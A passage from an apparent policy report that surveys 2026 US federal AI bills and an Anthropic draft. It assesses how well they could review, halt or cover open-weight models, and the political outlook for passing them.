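| FRONTIER Act (July) | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Catastrophic risks | Risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports |
| CHINA FIREWALL Act (October) | Federal agencies | National-security risks of Chinese models | No Chinese open-weight models on government devices |
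| Anthropic's draft (October) | The largest developers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Testing and outside evaluation, with a court able to halt a model |
| American AI Security Act (November) | Developers of covered foundation models | Cyber threats and chemical, biological or radiological weapons | NSA review before release |

*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the requirements of the FRONTIER Act. *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (MeriTalk) describes those of the American AI Security Act and the CHINA FIREWALL Act.

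The American AI Security Act would come closest to requiring a real test of open-weight models, if its definition of a covered model includes them. Developers would have to give the NSA access before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill also requires a review after substantial modification. That requirement works for a company that updates its own model, but an anonymous person who strips a model's safeguards is unlikely to submit it to the NSA.

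Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar for stopping a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Imminence is hard to show for published weights, since the harm may depend on someone who downloads them a year later. An order to suspend a model that is already public would not remove the copies people have downloaded. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. These thresholds would probably exclude many publishers of open weights.

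Neither of these legislative proposals lists explosives among the harms it covers, and Anthropic's also omits chemical weapons. Tech Against Terrorism complains of the same pattern in government testing.

Other legislators were more concerned with keeping open models American. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Uren reports that a congressional report in November also recommended building up American alternatives, but found its account of the specific security risks vague. Keeping Chinese models off government computers may protect government data, but it doesn't change what an attacker can download.

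Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on safety would depend on whether the federal duties were stricter than the state duties they replaced.

Congress had not passed a federal AI law when it left for the November elections, and Democrats then won both chambers. House Republicans still hoped to pass an AI bill, co-written by Obernolte, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

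Industry was already lobbying the next Congress. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had stressed the models' benefits, including lower costs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees support in both parties for rules on the most advanced models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Trump remained hostile to anything that might slow the industry. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him.
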